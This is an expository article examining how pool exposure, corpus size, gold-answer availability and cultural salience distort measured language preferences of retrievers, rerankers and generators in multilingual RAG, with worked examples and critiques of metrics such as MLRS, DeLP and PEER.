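# Structural factors that distort measurements of AI preferences: exposure, corpus size, text length and cultural salience

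## What a measured preference is and what can distort it

AI systems make choices such as which documents to show, which source to cite and which of two answers to rate higher. Researchers study these choices by running the same kind of test many times and counting how often each kind of item is chosen. When one kind comes out ahead, such as English documents over Korean ones or famous people over obscure ones, they often report that the system "prefers" it. A measured preference is a score showing that a system selects, ranks or rates one kind of item above another in a given test.

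A preference score depends on the test as well as the system. If most of the available documents are in English, most of the results will be too, even if the system selects documents without regard to language. A structural factor is a property of the data or the test that shifts a preference score independently of how the system handles any single item.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use "preference" to mean only that a model behaves as if an ordering of the items had produced its behaviour, so the word implies nothing about an inner life. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, distinguish preferences from motives. A questionnaire can show that a model picks outcome A over outcome B, but finding out whether the model writes a better essay when A is the reward requires a different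 experiment.

### The parts of the system and of the test

A language model learns from a very large body of text called a training corpus. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) indexed the whole corpus behind the open OLMo models and counted 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Such a count is rarely possible because most developers do not publish their training data.

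Many systems also search for documents before they answer, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. A retriever scores every document in a collection for how well it matches the question, then passes on the documents with the highest scores. A generator, which is a language model, reads the question and those documents and writes the answer, sometimes with citations. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) built a system that retrieves documents in several languages to answer questions about disputed territories. For a question about Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa that Morocco claims, their retriever could search English, Arabic and Spanish Wikipedia together and pass the ten highest-scoring passages to the generator. The retriever and generator are separate models with separate training corpora, so either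 one can be the source of a preference.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers that lets researchers compare systems. MKQA, a recurring benchmark in this field, contains 10,000 questions in parallel translations. In *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, Park and Lee (2025) use about 2,700 of these questions, chosen because a second resource, KILT, records where each answer appears in Wikipedia. A gold passage is one that a benchmark's makers have marked as containing the correct answer. Gold availability refers to whether such a passage exists and, if so, in which part of the collection.

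### Five ways to obtain a preference score

The most direct method is forced choice. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes two states of the world to a model, labelled A and B, and asks which it would prefer, allowing only a letter as the answer. It then swaps the options and asks again, because a model may favour whichever comes first, and records how often each option is chosen. Chawla and colleagues control for more, presenting every pair among fifty items in both orders, in four wordings and under random labels.

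A formula then turns the wins into a score for each item. In the common Bradley–Terry model, an item with score a beats an item with score b with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b). Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an item that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. The computer searches for the scores that best reproduce the observed choices.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) describes two forms of forced choice. In one, the model directly selects which of two values matters more, and researchers call the result a stated preference. In the other, the model chooses an action in a dilemma, and each choice counts as a win for the values behind that action. Researchers call this a revealed preference.

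In a rating task, the model scores each item on its own instead of comparing it with another. Mozafari and colleagues asked OLMo models to rate the popularity of a person, place or product from 0 to 1,000 three times, and averaged the results. They also had the models compare the same items in pairs. This measures how popular the models judge an item to be, which is different from how much they like it, but it still ranks some items above others.

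Researchers can measure a retriever's preferences from its rankings without asking about them, because it already ranks documents in normal use. *MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses parallel documents, which carry the same content in several languages, and counts how often the version in the query's language scores highest. Park and Lee instead translate documents into the query's language and measure how far they rise in the ranking, using a score called MultiLingualRankShift (MLRS).

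Citation counts are used to measure the generator's preferences. Li and colleagues calculate how often an answer cites documents in a given language and compare this rate with that language's share of the ten documents supplied. They call it a preference when the citation rate is far above the share, and an "anti-preference" when it is far below.

The last method uses differences in accuracy. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, give a model a statement and a set of English documents, and ask it to name the document that supports the statement. They then translate that document, leave the rest in English and repeat the test. If the model finds the right document more often when it is in English, the gap is the measured preference for English. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, keep the documents fixed and change the language of the question, then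 compare how often the answer follows the document in a given language. A gap in accuracy is a preference only in a weak sense, since a model that reads Korean badly could produce the same gap as one that reads it well but passes over Korean documents.

### Eighty English documents and twenty Korean ones

Suppose a collection holds 100 documents, 80 in English and 20 in Korean, all equally relevant to a question. A retriever with no language preference in effect picks its ten results at random. On average, eight will be English (10 × 80/100), and about four in five such draws will contain seven, eight or nine English documents. Someone who only counts results will see about four English documents for each Korean one and may well report a preference for English.

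The preference disappears when each language's share of the results is divided by its share of the pool. English makes up 80% of both and Korean makes up 20% of both, so the ratio is 1 for each language. A ratio of 1 means that the retriever returned a language in proportion to its share of the pool.

The raw count can even suggest the wrong preference. A second retriever might return six English documents and four Korean ones from the same collection. English makes up 60% of the results but 80% of the collection, a ratio of 0.75, while Korean makes up 40% of the results and 20% of the collection, a ratio of 2, so this retriever favours Korean. Ecologists studying an animal's habitat preference make the same correction by comparing the time it spends in woodland with the amount of woodland within its reach.

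Division is enough here only because the example makes all the documents equally relevant, and in real collections they may not be. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki and colleagues object to comparing citation rates with the language mix of the documents because the documents in one language may be more relevant or informative. *Where's Waldo?* raises a related problem with naturally occurring sources. When a fact is missing from one language's documents, a system may turn to documents in another language because they contain the fact, not because it prefers that language.

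### Two meanings of exposure

Papers in this field use "exposure" for two different quantities. Mozafari and colleagues mean training exposure, the number of times an item's name and its aliases occur in the training corpus. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, mean a language's average share of the top fifty documents that a retriever returns. This is a form of pool exposure, the share of documents of a given kind among those a system is offered or returns.

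Pool exposure and training exposure can differ widely for the same system. BGE-m3, a retriever that Park and colleagues use, learned from data that was 43.9% English and 20.5% Chinese, and those figures stay the same whatever collection it later searches. In the example above, adding sixty Korean documents would lower English's pool exposure from 80% to 50%, but changing its training exposure would require retraining the retriever. The two are easy to confuse because a language with a large presence online tends to have high exposure of both kinds.

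Whether pool exposure is a fair baseline depends on the pool. A generator does not control which documents it receives, so their language mix is a fair baseline for its citations. But a retriever's top fifty documents are its own output, so their language mix reflects the collection and may also reflect the preference that the researcher wants to measure.

### Structural priors

Park and colleagues call the structural factors that distort preference scores in multilingual retrieval "structural priors". In statistics, a prior is an expectation held before seeing any evidence. By analogy, a structural prior is a bias already present in the benchmark and the document collection before the retriever compares any document with a question.

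Park and colleagues name three main priors. Exposure is the share of the top fifty just described. The gold-availability prior is the fraction of questions in one language that have a gold passage in another language's collection. The cultural prior is the share of questions assigned to each language. A language model assigns each question to the language of the place or culture it is about, so a question on Hong Kong's return to China counts as Chinese. This prior captures one side of cultural salience, which covers both how prominent an item is in a culture and how closely a question is tied to one place. Park and colleagues also control for corpus size (the number of documents or passages of a given kind) and typical passage length, but they don't adjust for training exposure.

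### Confounds and mediators

Whether a factor should be removed from a score depends on its place in the chain of causes. A confound affects both the thing being compared and the score, so its effect can be mistaken for a preference. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, give the example of Alzheimer's disease and death. Age raises the risk of both, so a comparison of people with and without the disease is partly a comparison of older people with younger ones. In multilingual search, the topic of a question can be a confound. If the question is about a Korean village, the available documents are more likely to be in Korean, and the Korean ones are more likely to contain the details that earn a high rank. A researcher who overlooks the topic may attribute the high rank to the language.

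A mediator lies on the path between cause and effect. Schuler and colleagues describe how social and economic position influences diet, which in turn influences heart disease, so diet is a mediator. Similarly, training a retriever on a large amount of English might lead it to match English text more precisely, which would then raise English documents in the ranking. The precise matching is the mediator here, so comparing only languages that the retriever matches equally well would remove part of the effect that the researcher set out to measure.

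Adjusting for a mediator can distort the estimate of a total effect in any direction. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) simulate the effect of education on breast cancer. In their simulation, education lowers the risk by reducing smoking but raises it by more through its other effects, for a total increase of 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking, which in effect compares women with the same smoking habits, raises the estimate to 13 points because it removes the one path through which education lowers the risk.

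Statistical tests generally can't show which of the two roles a factor plays. Schuler and colleagues stress that researchers have to settle this beforehand, from what they know about the subject. This is fairly easy for some structural factors, but it is disputable whether training exposure is a confound at all.

Pool share in the 80/20 example doesn't fit either description well. It is more like a wrong denominator, and dividing by the right one corrects it. Park and colleagues still call the whole group "structural confounds".

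### Regression and residuals

When several structural factors affect a measurement, dividing by one share can't correct for all of them, so researchers use regression. A regression is a formula, fitted to data, that predicts one quantity from others, called predictors. In the simplest case, it is the straight line that runs closest to a set of points on a graph. The residual is the observed value minus the predicted value.

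The invented figures below give the pool share and preference score for each of four languages. The best-fitting line is predicted score = 30 + 0.5 × pool share.

| Language | Pool share (%) | Observed score | Predicted score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 34 | 35 | −1 |
| B | 20 | 43 | 40 | +3 |
| C | 30 | 42 | 45 | −3 |
| D | 40 | 51 | 50 | +1 |

The best line is the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals, which is 20 here. Language D has the highest observed score, but its large pool share accounts for nearly all of its lead. Language B stands out most after adjusting for pool share. A regression with more predictors works the same way, with a separate weight for each predictor.

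Park and colleagues apply this idea to MLRS by predicting it from the structural priors and treating the residual as the retriever's own preference, which they call Debiased Language Preference (DeLP). The residual may differ from that preference, however, because it contains everything the predictors fail to account for, including chance, measurement error and any omitted structural factors. If one of the predictors is a mediator, the regression also subtracts part of the preference with the distortion.

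## How a language preference is scored in multilingual search

DeLP is an adjusted version of MLRS, so any flaw in MLRS can carry over into it. MLRS is based on the idea that translating a document would not change its rank if the retriever ranked documents purely by content. If a document ranks higher after translation, its original language had apparently lowered its rank.

### The three stages of MLRS

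In the first stage, the retriever searches documents in several languages and returns a ranked list, with rank 1 at the top. Park and Lee use lists of fifty. In the second stage, a translation model translates all documents in other languages into the query's language. In the third, an encoder ranks the translated documents by how close they are in meaning to the original query. An encoder is a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure this closeness.

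A document's gain is the number of places it climbs, and a document that falls gets a gain of zero. The maximum gain is the climb to first place. The score for one query is the total gain as a percentage of the total maximum gain:

gain = max(initial rank − new rank, 0)

maximum gain = initial rank − 1

score = 100 × (sum of gains) / (sum of maximum gains)

MLRS is the average of this score over all queries. Park and Lee illustrate the calculation with three documents:

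| Document | Initial rank | New rank | Gain | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 19 |
| 3 | 36 | 14 | 22 | 35 |
| Total | | | 34 | 60 |

The score is 100 × 34/60, or 56.7. The first document fell five places. If falls counted, the total gain would be 29 and the score 48.3.

One case from the data shows the effect that MLRS is meant to capture. For a Korean question about when slavery ended in the British Caribbean, an English passage with the relevant history ranked 34th. After the passage was translated into Korean, it ranked 2nd.

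### The raw scores and the case for an English preference

The test uses the MKQA questions that overlap with KILT, 2,827 in each language according to the paper's table of statistics (the main text gives 2.7K). BGE-m3 produces the initial list from Wikipedia passages in thirteen languages. BGE-m3 and two other encoders, both from the Sentence-BERT family, then re-rank the list separately. Park and Lee also test mixed pairs, in which they translate documents into a language other than the query's.

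The table gives the averages over the three encoders for the eight main languages.

| Query language | Documents translated into the query's language | Documents translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Korean | 42.2 | 44.4 |
| Chinese | 45.8 | 45.4 |
| Japanese | 45.5 | 45.4 |
| French | 43.7 | 47.8 |
| Italian | 41.7 | 47.3 |
| Portuguese | 39.8 | 47.2 |
| Spanish | 41.3 | 47.4 |

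For five of the seven other languages, documents gain more from translation into English than into the language of the question. For Chinese and Japanese, the two gains are nearly equal. Averaged over query languages, English scores 47.7 as a target language, while the other twelve all score between 34 and 38.

Park and Lee conclude that retrievers prefer English as well as the query's own language. They attribute the preference for English to its abundance in pre-training data. They sort languages by their share of the training corpus of Llama 2, a language model, which is 89.7% English and 0.06% Korean. Llama 2 plays no part in the retrieval, so its corpus is only a rough guide to what the retriever and encoders were trained on.

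### How the language mix of the list enters the score

MLRS measures how far documents rise in the ranking after translation. Park and colleagues (2026) describe it as measuring "how often the retriever surfaces evidence" in each language, but the formula doesn't count this. Because it compares each document with a translation of itself, the score seems unaffected by pool composition.

Ranks are relative, so a document can climb only if others fall or leave the list. If a list of fifty contains no Korean documents and the translation model translates all fifty into Korean, any place one document gains is lost by another. If 22 of the fifty are already in English and the other 28 are translated into English, all 28 can climb past the 22. The room for gains therefore grows with the number of documents already in the target language.

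The effect is stronger if the new ranking contains only the translated documents, which is how Park and Lee describe their third stage. The 22 English documents then drop out, and the other 28 take ranks 1 to 28. A document that started at rank 40 rises at least 12 places, even if the encoder ranks it last.

This would produce a positive score even without any language preference. Suppose that a share s of the list is already in the target language and that the encoder puts the remaining documents in random order. If the list has length 1, a translated document starts at a random point between 0 and 1 and ends at a random point between 0 and 1 − s. Its average climb, counting falls as zero, is (1 + s + s²)/6. The average maximum climb is 1/2, so the expected score is 100 × (1 + s + s²)/3. Even when s is 0, the score is 33.3, because a random shuffle lifts some documents and falls count as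 zero.

The shares in this table come from Park and Lee's own count of the documents retrieved.

| Query language | Target language | Share of list in target language (%) | Score expected from random order | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 44.1 | 54.5 | 56.8 |
| Korean | Korean | 17.4 | 40.1 | 42.2 |
| Korean | English | 23.1 | 42.8 | 44.4 |
| French | English | 29.9 | 46.3 | 47.8 |
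| Portuguese | Portuguese | 13.8 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| English | Korean | 1.6 | 33.9 | 33.9 |

For all 64 combinations of the eight main languages, the expected score is within three points of the observed one. The language mix of the list could therefore explain nearly the whole range of scores, from 34 to 57. The observed scores are all slightly higher than the expected ones. A weak preference would cause this, but so would variation in s between questions, because of the squared term.

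The calculation assumes that documents already in the target language are dropped from the list. Park and Lee don't state this explicitly, and their one example of a mixed pair (an English query, with all non-English passages translated into Korean) suggests a different rule for those pairs. It is also odd that a competent encoder's ranking would look like a random shuffle of the first one. The evidence for this explanation is its close fit to the scores, but another mechanism might fit them too.

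It would also explain a correlation that the two papers interpret in opposite ways. Park and Lee find a correlation of 0.986 between a language's MLRS and its average share of the retrieved documents, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, and present this as proof that MLRS works. Park and colleagues find correlations of about 0.99 and take them as a sign that structural factors have contaminated the score, which is their reason for proposing DeLP. The second interpretation is more plausible, because a measure of preference should be able to differ from a count of the documents retrieved in each language. The later paper is wrong to describe the MLRS formula as a frequency, but the scores do track frequency closely.

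Two other factors affect the score regardless of the mix of languages. The first is translation quality. For a Korean question about consecutive free throws, the translation model turned a Japanese baseball passage into many repetitions of "Changing the line-up", and the passage rose from rank 31 to rank 5. The second is differences between models. BGE-m3 always produces the first ranking, so when another encoder produces the second, a document may change rank because the models differ. Since falls in rank count as zero, these differences can only add to the score.

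### Tracing an answer back to its source

Another kind of measure traces the content of a finished answer back to the document it came from. For *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025) built a collection of 170 documents about an invented festival and an invented war, so that no model could answer from memory. Each subject has two versions with conflicting facts or opinions, and they used Google Translate to make both versions available in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi.

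To test a generator, the researchers give it two versions of a document, each in a different language, and ask a question. They translate the answer into English and compare it with two reference answers, each written from one version alone. They use keywords to compare short factual answers and BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, to compare longer ones. On average, 42% of answers came from the document in the query's language, 29.6% came from the one in a foreign language, 8.6% combined both, and about 20% matched neither.

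A document's language seems to matter mainly when two documents give conflicting answers, and much less when only a foreign-language document contains the answer. When the two documents contradicted each other, 35% of answers followed the one in the query's language and 12% followed the foreign one. When only one document contained the fact, 41% of answers followed it if it was in the query's language and 40% if it was in a foreign language.

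Sharma and colleagues also tested eight commercial retrievers on this collection. Each language makes up about a fifth of the collection, yet documents in the query's language filled 68% of the top ten places, more than three times their share. Because the collection is balanced, this is better evidence than MLRS for a same-language preference. The evidence for a general English preference is weaker. When there were no relevant documents in the query's language, OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models mostly favoured English documents, but its older ada-002 model and Voyage's voyage-2 favoured Arabic ones.

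The method doesn't control for the effects of machine-translating the documents, questions and answers, so an answer drawn from a Hindi document may match its reference less well just because translation changed the wording. The researchers also chose the BERTScore cut-offs for "both" and "neither" by inspecting examples. A model's weak reading ability in a language can also be mistaken for a preference against it, and the study doesn't examine the influence of pre-training in depth.

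Park and Lee measure a generator's language preference by having it answer the same question in eight languages from the same documents. A language's score is the average similarity of its answer to the other seven, with no comparison to a source. In one example, GPT-4o-mini's answers all link rising warm air to low pressure. The Spanish answer scores 0.932 and the Chinese one 0.885, although they mean the same thing. Five of the eight languages use the Latin script and four of those are closely related, so a Spanish answer is compared with more closely related languages than a Chinese one is. The finding that generators prefer Latin-script languages may partly reflect the choice of languages.

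### Counting the languages that rerankers select

A reranker is a second model that reorders the retriever's list and passes only the best few documents to the generator. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) count how many of those documents are in each language. The retriever, BGE-m3, fetches fifty passages from Wikipedia in thirteen languages, and a reranker picks five. With the BGE reranker, English and the query's language together make up "more than 70%" of the selected passages according to the paper's introduction, but "around 60%" according to its results section.

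Neither figure accounts for which languages the fifty retrieved documents were in. Park and Lee used the same retriever, thirteen languages and set of questions, and found that English and the query's language already make up about 45% of the retrieved documents on average. Relative to that baseline, the reranker raises their share by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. It still concentrates the results in those two languages, but far less than a comparison with two languages out of thirteen (15%) would suggest.

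Relevance could account for some of the rest, since most of MKQA's known answers are in English Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues try to rule this out by sorting the fifty passages by language, generating one answer from each group, and keeping the one that best matches the answer key. With Llama as the generator, the average score rises from 48.9 to 63.6, and the best answers come from a wide range of languages. They conclude that good evidence exists in many languages and that rerankers fail to select it because of their language bias.

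The test makes that conclusion easy to reach because it allows up to thirteen attempts at each question. Even two independent attempts that each succeed half the time will produce at least one success in three cases out of four. When several languages tie for the best answer, the method divides the credit equally among them. If ten languages all lead to the right answer, English gets a tenth of the credit, even though English documents alone would have been enough. Credit can therefore be spread across many languages even when a reranker would lose nothing by choosing English.

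Wang and colleagues' main example also fits the language explanation poorly. Asked in English who plays the blue lady in *The Fifth Element*, the system wrongly names Milla Jovovich, while a German passage naming the right actress, Maïwenn, is ranked tenth. Wang and colleagues say documents in the query's language displaced it, but the top five passages are in Spanish, English, Italian, Russian and Chinese, so the reranker misjudged relevance here.

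The same paper uses a second measure, PEER, which accounts for relevance more directly. It takes only the documents that led to good answers and tests whether their ranks differ by language. The score is a p-value, the probability of seeing differences at least this large if language had no effect on rank, and a higher score counts as fairer. The BGE reranker scores 0.59, and 0.66 after further training on documents that led to good answers. Each question has only about seven such documents, in about three languages. A test on so few documents will often miss a real difference, so a high PEER score may be due only to the small sample.

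## Corpus size and where the correct answer is stored

In the 80/20 example, English filled most of the results only because it made up most of the collection. In a real benchmark, English may also be the only language with a page that counts as correct. Park and colleagues give figures for both factors, using the same MKQA questions and Wikipedia passages they use to calculate MLRS.

### How a large collection fills the list

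The list includes only the fifty best passages, so a language with more passages has more chances to appear on it. The collection holds about 132 million passages, of which 25 million are in English and 1.6 million in Korean. If relevance scores were distributed the same way in every language, a list would contain nine or ten English passages on average, and more than half the lists would contain no Korean passage.

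The table sets the size of seven of the thirteen Wikipedia editions beside the places they actually take in the top fifty.

| Language | Passages (millions) | Share of collection (%) | Share of top fifty, English questions (%) | Share of top fifty, questions in the same language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25 | 19.0 | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| Japanese | 27 | 20.5 | 1.4 | 22.6 |
| German | 14 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 15.1 |
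| French | 13 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 21.4 |
| Chinese | 11 | 8.4 | 1.3 | 23.2 |
| Korean | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 17.4 |
| Finnish | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 7.9 |

The collection is the same for every question, so if only size mattered, English passages would make up 19% of every list. They make up 44% for English questions, 23% for Korean ones and 29% on average. In the lists for Korean questions, Korean passages are 14 times as common as in the collection, while English passages are only 1.2 times as common. A plain count would suggest a preference for English, because English passages outnumber Korean ones in those lists (23% to 17%).

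Dividing by collection size also distorts the comparison. For English questions, Finnish passages are 2.2 times as common in the list as in the collection, and English passages are 2.3 times as common. The Finnish ratio is probably high because a small encyclopedia covers well-known subjects first, so a larger share of its passages bear on an ordinary question, and not because the retriever favours Finnish almost as much as English. The ratio for Japanese is distorted in the opposite direction. Japanese has the most passages of any edition, partly because its passages are shorter, yet it fills only 1.4% of the lists for English questions. The ideal baseline would be the number of passages on each question's subject, and the total number of passages is a poor substitute for it.

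### When only one language has the accepted answer

The availability of correct answers can push a system towards one language more directly. Suppose that 90 out of 100 questions have a page with the correct answer only in English, and the other ten have one in both English and Korean. A retriever that always ranks a correct page first, and chooses at random when there are two, will put English first about 95 times. It has no language preference, but if it avoided English, it would miss the correct answer to 90 questions.

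Park and colleagues tested the effect on MLRS by shifting the gold answers in steps from all Korean to all English. MLRS varied by 10.4 points, nearly half the gap between the lowest and highest scores in the original comparison (34 and 57). They don't explain how they shifted the answers. The MLRS formula doesn't use gold labels, so the change must have affected the scores through the questions or documents in the test.

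The paper reports that, in the actual benchmark, 73.29% of gold availability is in English and about 1% is in each of the other languages it lists.

### Counting the gold pages

For each of the 2,827 questions, KILT records the identifiers of the English Wikipedia pages that contain the answer, and all thirteen translations of the question share those pages. Park and colleagues followed Wikipedia's interlanguage links, which connect pages on the same subject, and checked whether the linked page was in their copy of each edition. They counted a page once even if it held several gold passages. Finally, they divided the count by 2,827 × 13 = 36,751, the number of combinations of a question and a query language.

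The last column of the table divides the same counts by 2,827 instead.

| Edition | Count | Reported share (% of 36,751) | Share of 2,827 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26,934 | 73.29 | – |
| Japanese | 513 | 1.40 | 18.1 |
| German | 435 | 1.18 | 15.4 |
| Korean | 306 | 0.83 | 10.8 |
| Chinese | 287 | 0.78 | 10.2 |
| Arabic | 214 | 0.58 | 7.6 |
| Thai | 187 | 0.51 | 6.6 |

A share of 1.18% is implausibly low if it counts every question whose subject has a page on German Wikipedia. The German edition has more than half as many passages as the English one, and many of the questions concern famous people, films and events. For the question about *The Fifth Element*, Wang and colleagues' search found pages about the film in at least six languages, including German. Even among questions about German-speaking places, Park and colleagues find a German gold page for only 16.7%.

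Their appendices offer two explanations. One is that pages or interlanguage links may be missing, but this would have to be true for nearly 99 questions in 100. The other is that counting pages instead of passages lowers the total, but the same rule applies to English, so it does little to explain the gap between languages. They also argue that even 1% is substantial, at about 367 gold pages. Under their method each question appears thirteen times, so 367 entries would come from only about 28 questions.

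Another possibility is that the figures count only pages found in a single language. The main text describes English Wikipedia as the "sole repository" of the correct evidence for most questions, and according to Park and colleagues' project page, over 70% of gold passages exist only in English. The appendices contradict this by defining a page as available in an edition if it exists there, even if other editions also have it.

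The English figure of 73% does look like an exclusive count. According to the appendix, 2,404 of the 2,827 questions have a gold page in at least one edition. Every gold page comes from English Wikipedia, so an inclusive count for English should be about 85%. The German figure can't be exclusive in the same way, because a page reached through a link from English Wikipedia does not exist only in German.

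The counts also fail an arithmetic check. If all translations of a question share the same gold pages, each question adds either 13 or nothing to a language's count. Every count should then be a multiple of 13, but none of the seven is.

Park and colleagues write in their main text that they use Wikipedia in English and in the user's language. The 435 may therefore be the number of German questions with a gold page in both German and English, and the 26,934 may be the number of remaining questions, summed across all query languages, with a gold page only in English. This reading would fit all these numbers. It would leave an average of 396 for the six languages missing from the table, well within the range of those listed. German coverage would then be 15% of all questions, and the reported 1.18% would come from dividing by a number thirteen times too large. This is a reconstruction from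 totals, and the paper gives no breakdown that could confirm it. Even 15% seems low for German, so missing links may also have reduced the count.

### A skew partly built into the benchmark

MKQA translates questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches in English, and KILT marks the answers in English Wikipedia. A Korean page without an English counterpart can therefore never count as gold, however well it answers the question. If the benchmark had used Korean searches and marked the answers in Korean Wikipedia, the same 132 million passages would have shown a skew towards Korean. Gold availability depends heavily on where people looked for answers. Park and colleagues largely accept this and describe the English skew as a property of standard benchmarks.

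They also warn that a question without a local gold page may still be answerable. As evidence, they compare answers with and without retrieval. Retrieval raises the score of Qwen3-235B, a language model, from 27.5 to 42.3 on Korean questions and from 30.6 to 45.6 on Arabic ones. The gains are much smaller elsewhere. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash goes from 30.7 to 30.9 on Chinese questions. Retrieval helps, but the search includes English Wikipedia, so the gains may come from the English gold pages.

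### Translating the question into English

Many multilingual systems translate each question into English before searching, a method called English pivoting. Park and colleagues argue that this works because the evidence is in English, whereas researchers have often attributed its success to the generator's better command of English.

They measure recall (the percentage of questions for which a gold page appears in the top fifty) and the accuracy of the final answer. Accuracy is the percentage of three-character sequences in the reference answer that also occur in the system's answer. If the reference answer is "Paris", the sequences are "Par", "ari" and "ris", so any answer containing "Paris" scores 100.

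| Question language | Recall, original question | Recall, English translation | Qwen3 accuracy, original question | Qwen3 accuracy, English translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 13.4 | 23.6 | 47.8 | 55.1 |
| German | 21.6 | 26.4 | 63.8 | 60.7 |
| Japanese | 16.8 | 25.8 | 46.6 | 59.3 |
| Korean | 15.6 | 24.8 | 40.1 | 54.6 |
| Thai | 21.9 | 27.6 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| Chinese | 16.5 | 26.5 | 37.5 | 59.5 |

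Recall rises for all six languages. This fits the explanation that the evidence is in English, but the gain also depends on how the retriever matches languages. The language of the gold pages determines which language is worth translating into. Translation then helps to the extent that the retriever matches questions and pages better when they share a language. A retriever that matched equally well across languages would gain nothing from it, whichever language the gold pages were in.

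Accuracy does not always rise with recall. After translation, the retriever finds more gold pages for German questions, but Qwen3's accuracy on them falls by 3.1 points. Its accuracy on Spanish questions also falls, from 63.8 to 61.9. On German questions, accuracy rises by 1.7 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 2.8 with DeepSeek-v3.1. All three generators use the same retriever, so the difference in direction must come from the generators and can't be explained only by where the evidence is stored.

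Scoring may also explain part of the large gains in other languages. Qwen3's scores range from 37.5 to 63.8 before translation and from 54.6 to 61.9 after it. That would happen if the system answered the translated questions in English and Park and colleagues compared the answers with English references. Their description of the prompts is unclear on this, as it mentions both concise English answers and answers in a specified language. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the language of the answer matters a great deal. Even when they keep the best of up to thirteen answers to each question, Qwen2.5 scores only 42.8 on Chinese questions, compared with 76.2 on English ones. Some of the 22-point gain for Chinese could therefore come from English answers being easier to match to the reference.

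### Relevant documents that nobody judged

Another possible explanation for the German result is that German questions retrieve German pages that contain the answer but have no gold label. These pages count as failures in the recall score, but the generator can still use them to answer correctly.

This is a version of an old problem in information retrieval. A large collection has too many documents for people to judge them all, so they usually judge a pool of the top results from several existing systems. A new system may then return relevant documents that were never in the pool. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) describes two common workarounds: leaving unjudged documents out of the evaluation, or counting them as irrelevant. The second penalises a system for finding relevant documents that earlier systems missed.

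The penalty can grow as retrievers improve. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested four retrievers on 858 questions from multi-turn conversations, each with at least one gold document. They took the top five documents for each question and looked at the sets that contained no gold document. A language model judge found the answer in 28% of these sets for the weakest retriever and in 72% for the strongest, although evaluators often assume that such sets lack the answer.

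In one case, a user asks why glucose meters don't react to other sugars. The retriever finds a passage explaining that the meter relies on an enzyme specific to glucose. The gold document contains the same passage word for word, but the benchmark marks the retrieved document as irrelevant.

A lenient judge could have produced the high percentages by accepting any document on the right topic. Kochergin and Konovalov therefore gave a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the same sets of documents for three of the retrievers. It answered 62–67% of the questions correctly when the judge had found the answer in the documents, and 23–30% when the judge had not. Without documents it answered 1%, but it had been told to abstain in that case. The judge's verdicts therefore help predict whether a model can answer from the documents. Six other judges or panels gave different percentages but the same trend.

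The study compares retrievers, not languages, but the same reasoning applies to a benchmark with answers marked in English Wikipedia. The better a retriever handles Korean, the more Korean passages it can find that answer the question but earn no credit. Using a language model to fill in the missing labels would help, but *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* points out that a model used as a judge can also serve as a ranker, so it may confirm its own ranking decisions. A judge that reads English best could therefore bring back the language skew.

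### Judging documents by the answers they produce

Wang and colleagues judge evidence by the answer a generator writes from it, without using gold labels. Their "oracle" is the best-of-thirteen test described earlier. With Llama, the oracle beats ordinary reranking by 9.2 points for English questions, 13.7 for German, 15.5 for Korean and 20.9 for Arabic.

This method also doesn't cleanly separate what a document contributes from what the generator learned in training. In Park and colleagues' comparison, Gemini scores 57.1 on Spanish questions without documents and 58.8 with them. A generator that has memorized the answer can give it whatever language the documents are in, and the oracle will then credit languages that contributed nothing. Wang and colleagues use smaller models, which have probably memorized less, but the problem remains.

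Their attempt to fix the reranker's language bias is a better test of how much that bias matters. They trained the BGE reranker on documents that had led four generators to good answers, regardless of language. Its choice of languages moved much closer to the oracle's, with the distance between the two distributions falling from 0.203 to 0.090 on a standard measure where 0 means identical. With Llama, however, the score rose only from 48.9 to 49.9, while the oracle reached 63.6. If language choice were the main reason for the poorer answers, cutting that distance by more than half should have recovered much of the lost accuracy. Most of the oracle's advantage therefore seems to come from something else, such as the extra attempts or better choices among documents in the same language.

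### What retrievers learn from relevance labels

Labels also affect the models themselves, because developers train retrievers on documents that people have marked as relevant. If these documents share some feature, a retriever may learn to treat it as a sign of relevance for any question. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) calls this a relevance prior, meaning the probability that a document is relevant before anyone has asked a question.

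They first created such a prior on purpose. They put a meaningless tag on 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and on 10% of the unjudged ones, then trained two small retrievers on the result. In a test where half of the relevant documents had the tag, the retrievers were worse at retrieving the untagged ones. The effect disappeared when the tag had been equally common in both groups during training. BM25, a formula that ranks documents by matching words and is not trained on labels, showed no effect in either case.

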